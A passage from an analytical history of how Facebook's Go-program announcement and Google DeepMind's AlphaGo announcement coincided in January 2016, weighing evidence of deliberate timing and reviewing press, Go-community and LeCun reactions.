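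HAL 90210's figure of ten hours between the two announcements is therefore right, and Guarino's "about twelve hours" is a loose estimate. Popular Science's "a day before" is correct only in Pacific time. Zuckerberg posted at almost 3 a.m. on Wednesday in New York, so Noyes, in *Naysayers forced to eat words as Google's AI masters ancient game*, correctly dated the post to Wednesday. Clark used Pacific time and wrote "on Tuesday". The Next Web, in an article dated 28 January, put Facebook's news "yesterday" and Google's "today". Those dates were accurate in Seoul, where Google's announcement came at 3 a.m. on the 28th.

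Zuckerberg's post came ten hours before the AlphaGo announcement, so "a day before" overstates Facebook's lead. Most of those hours were overnight in California, but they covered the whole working day in London, and several British outlets published stories about Facebook's program before they could write about Google's.

### Whether Facebook knew

On Coulom's mailing list, Gian-Carlo Pascutto at first suspected Google, rather than Facebook, of timing its announcement. He pointed out that the match with Fan Hui was months old and thought the announcement looked "like a direct response to the press Facebook was getting". Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind answered five minutes later that the release date had been set for some weeks. In the thread *Facebook is developing a Go AI* on the Go players' forum, a member called mumps argued that Google could not have chosen the date anyway, because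 it had to wait for the journal Nature. Both points are convincing, so either Facebook timed its post deliberately or the two announcements coincided by chance.

Schrittwieser also offered an explanation, writing that a journalist seemed to have asked Facebook for comment a day earlier. This is the most specific evidence that Facebook knew, and it comes from a named person who wrote within half an hour of the announcement. But Schrittwieser worked for the rival company and was passing on something second-hand. Clark's story gives his account some support. It appeared just as Google's news became public, yet it quotes a Facebook spokesman, Ari Entin, and compares the two programs using data from both companies, so Clark had probably been in touch with Facebook beforehand. But that could have been after Zuckerberg's post, and Clark could have asked about Facebook's Go research without mentioning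 AlphaGo.

An anonymous source went further in Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016), saying that a number of people in Facebook's AI team knew DeepMind's announcement was coming. The source added about Zuckerberg, "I believe he knew", but this was only a guess based on rumours. Business Insider also cited a journalist who tweeted about having had a tip before Zuckerberg posted. Many journalists knew about the announcement under embargo, so the tweet is little evidence of what Facebook knew.

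The rumours had spread beyond the two companies. ITPro's *Facebook's AI engine becoming more intelligent than humans* is about Zuckerberg's post and doesn't mention AlphaGo's win, so its reporter apparently wrote it before the announcement. It ends with rumours that Google was closer than Facebook to beating human players.

#### The revised paper

Business Insider also suspected that Facebook had rushed out the new version of its paper, "complete with several typos". The paper does contain slips, such as "position mark" for "position mask", but so do plenty of preprints, and the timing is better evidence. Tian and Zhu submitted the revision about a day before Zuckerberg posted and almost 35 hours before Google's announcement. If a journalist first contacted Facebook on 26 January, as Schrittwieser's message implies, that contact could have prompted the post but came too late to prompt the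 revision. Google's news could explain the revision only if it reached Facebook by the 25th, the day HAL 90210 says the press was notified. That is possible, but it leaves very little time.

No one could have produced the new results in an evening, since they included a stable 5 dan rank on KGS, 250 games against Pachi and third place in the KGS tournament of 10 January. At most, Tian and Zhu could have hurried the writing. They also had an ordinary reason to update the paper, because they had submitted it to a machine learning conference in November. The preprint server normally releases each day's papers at about 5 p.m. California time, so the new version would have become public on 26 January, a few hours before Zuckerberg linked to it.

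#### Other reasons for the post

Facebook had been talking about its Go program for months. Programmers discussed it on 3 November 2015 in *Facebook Go AI* (2015), another thread on the same mailing list. Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to write about AI. Trusted Reviews mentioned in its story about the post that earlier in January he had made building himself an AI assistant his project for the year.

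MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected* reported that LeCun posted an update on the same night as Zuckerberg. Two senior people wrote about one small project within hours of each other, which suggests that Facebook had planned some publicity, though a company might do that for any new paper.

Facebook also announced its annual results on the afternoon of 27 January. According to Facebook's *Q4 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), Zuckerberg's opening remarks covered AI that answers questions about pictures and describes photos to blind people, but not Go. If the post had been meant to prepare investors for the call, he would probably have mentioned Go there. But he may have dropped the subject after Google's news that morning, so the omission is only weak evidence about the post's purpose.

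#### What the evidence supports

Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but the timing is harder to explain by chance. Facebook could have publicised its tournament result on any day after 10 January, so a post timed at random would rarely have fallen within ten hours of Google's announcement. Facebook's researchers also had good reason to be watching for news, because Hassabis had publicly hinted at a big surprise about Go, and Kierulf was already writing about the hint in November.

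People at Facebook therefore probably knew an announcement was close and timed their own publicity accordingly. It is much less clear that Zuckerberg knew what Google would announce. A rumour about a big Go result might not have included the score or the opponent, and someone who knew that AlphaGo had beaten a professional 5–0 would have had little to gain from writing "We're getting close" a few hours earlier. But he may simply have wanted Facebook's program to appear in the next day's stories, as it did.

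Zuckerberg, LeCun and Tian do not seem to have explained the timing in public. Tian's message to the mailing list that evening only congratulated DeepMind on "Amazing results".

### The press

The first stories took the post at face value. Trusted Reviews wrote that if Tian's research succeeded, Facebook would become "the first company" to build a program that could beat the best human players. A member of Coulom's mailing list described a BBC story as being about how Facebook was "getting close to top pro level". Facebook's best program was then ranked 5 dan amateur on KGS.

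ITPro exaggerated the most, both in its headline and in its report that Facebook's system was playing people and "almost beating them every time". Neither the post nor the paper supports this. ITPro also named Cornell University as a research partner, apparently because Cornell ran the preprint server.

The tone changed quickly after Google's announcement. Business Insider, which counted more than 200 outlets covering AlphaGo, wrote that the news at first seemed "to make a mockery of Zuckerberg's brag". HAL 90210 was the most openly amused. The column's subtitle described Zuckerberg as trying to steal DeepMind's thunder. It called third place in a tournament for programs "Not bad", but added that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui a month before Facebook published even its first draft. Guarino called the post a "preemptive strike".

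Other outlets only hinted that the timing was deliberate. Popular Science found it suspicious, but also explained Facebook's method and included LeCun's point that the program was still in development. Gizmodo's *Google Just Beat Facebook in Race to Artificial Intelligence Milestone* called the timing a coincidence, perhaps sincerely, and ended by telling both companies to keep going. Like BuzzFeed News' *Google Beats Facebook In The Race To Defeat The Ancient Game Go*, it presented the day as a race with a winner, which made Facebook's effort, the work of one researcher and a former intern, look larger than it was.

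Some reporters avoided the drama. Clark reported that AlphaGo had scored higher than Facebook's program, and that Hassabis was thinking of following Facebook's lead by letting people play AlphaGo online. MIT Technology Review described Facebook's work as "at an earlier stage". InformationWeek's *Google Scores Huge Win For Artificial Intelligence In Go Match* was less fair. It said Zuckerberg's post "made no mention of Google's achievement", although he had posted before the announcement, while the achievement was still under embargo.

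Two mistakes in this coverage matter more because they make the case against Facebook look stronger than it was. One is Guarino's description of Fan Hui as "one of the best in the world", which he was not. Guarino's charge that Zuckerberg probably knew his claim about the best human players was false depends on that description.

Business Insider wrote that Tian had told Wired in December of a "friendly rivalry" between Facebook and DeepMind and of the "pride" waiting for whoever solved Go first. In Wired's article, another Facebook researcher, Rob Fergus, acknowledged the rivalry. "Friendly rivalry" was the reporter's paraphrase, the rival was Google as a whole, and Fergus said the rivalry drove Facebook only in a small way. Tian had described Go as a problem that was attractive because it was hard. Business Insider therefore attributed to Tian, who wrote Facebook's program, a competitive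 motive he had not expressed.

### Go players and programmers

Go organisations treated the post as good news for the game. The British Go Association reprinted it in full without criticism, and the American Go Association added it to its report on AlphaGo, saying Zuckerberg had written it "earlier today".

Reactions in the forum thread were more mixed. Members had known about the program since November, when one of them dismissed it as "mostly marketing hype so far". In January a member called Javaness2 hoped the publicity would bring in new players, "even if the machines are getting closer to beating us all". Another member, Uberdude, was pleased that millions of people would see a post about Go and wished that a popular comment under it would tell them where to learn the game, but thought the "bragging about only taking 6 months" was a bit off. When Google's news arrived a few hours later,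 Uberdude thought it trumped Facebook's and saw "no coincidence in timing".

On the mailing list, the programmers who had competed against darkforest mostly wanted to read DeepMind's article and said little about Facebook. John Tromp looked forward to matches between Google and Facebook in which human professionals would provide "commentary on their superiors", but no such matches took place. Later in the forum thread, a member replied "The Russians never went to the moon" to someone who had asked whether Facebook had given up on Go.

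### March 2016

Zuckerberg wrote about Go again on 12 March, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol for the third time and won the match. He congratulated the DeepMind team on a "historic milestone in AI research", according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Nerd Throws Heavy Shade at Google Over AlphaGo Victories*. The message that Netimperative quoted did not mention Facebook's own program.

By then, the press was exaggerating the January post. Gizmodo recalled Zuckerberg announcing that Facebook was "so very close" to a program that could play Go successfully. Netimperative wrote that Google put AlphaGo up against Lee before Facebook could show off its achievement, which implied that Facebook had an unrevealed program of similar strength. Facebook's Darkforest was about to play in Tokyo, where it would lose to a professional despite a three-stone handicap.

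LeCun was less gracious than his employer. Gizmodo reported that his posts during the match began mildly and became sharper, with jokes when Lee won the fourth game. Netimperative reported that he had joked about "BettaGo" and linked to articles that called AlphaGo's success overblown. Gizmodo saw the posts as sour grapes, but noted that LeCun did not speak for all of Facebook.

Amid the jokes, LeCun raised a serious objection. Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief* reported that he had taken exception to someone else's post about the victory. He argued that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without anyone supplying correct answers or rewards, and that researchers did not yet know how to make machines learn that way. DeepMind's reply, which Netimperative also carried, discussed reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error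 training AlphaGo had used when playing against itself. LeCun's objection was to what a win at Go meant for AI, not to how well AlphaGo played, and it applied equally to darkforest, which had learned by copying recorded human moves.
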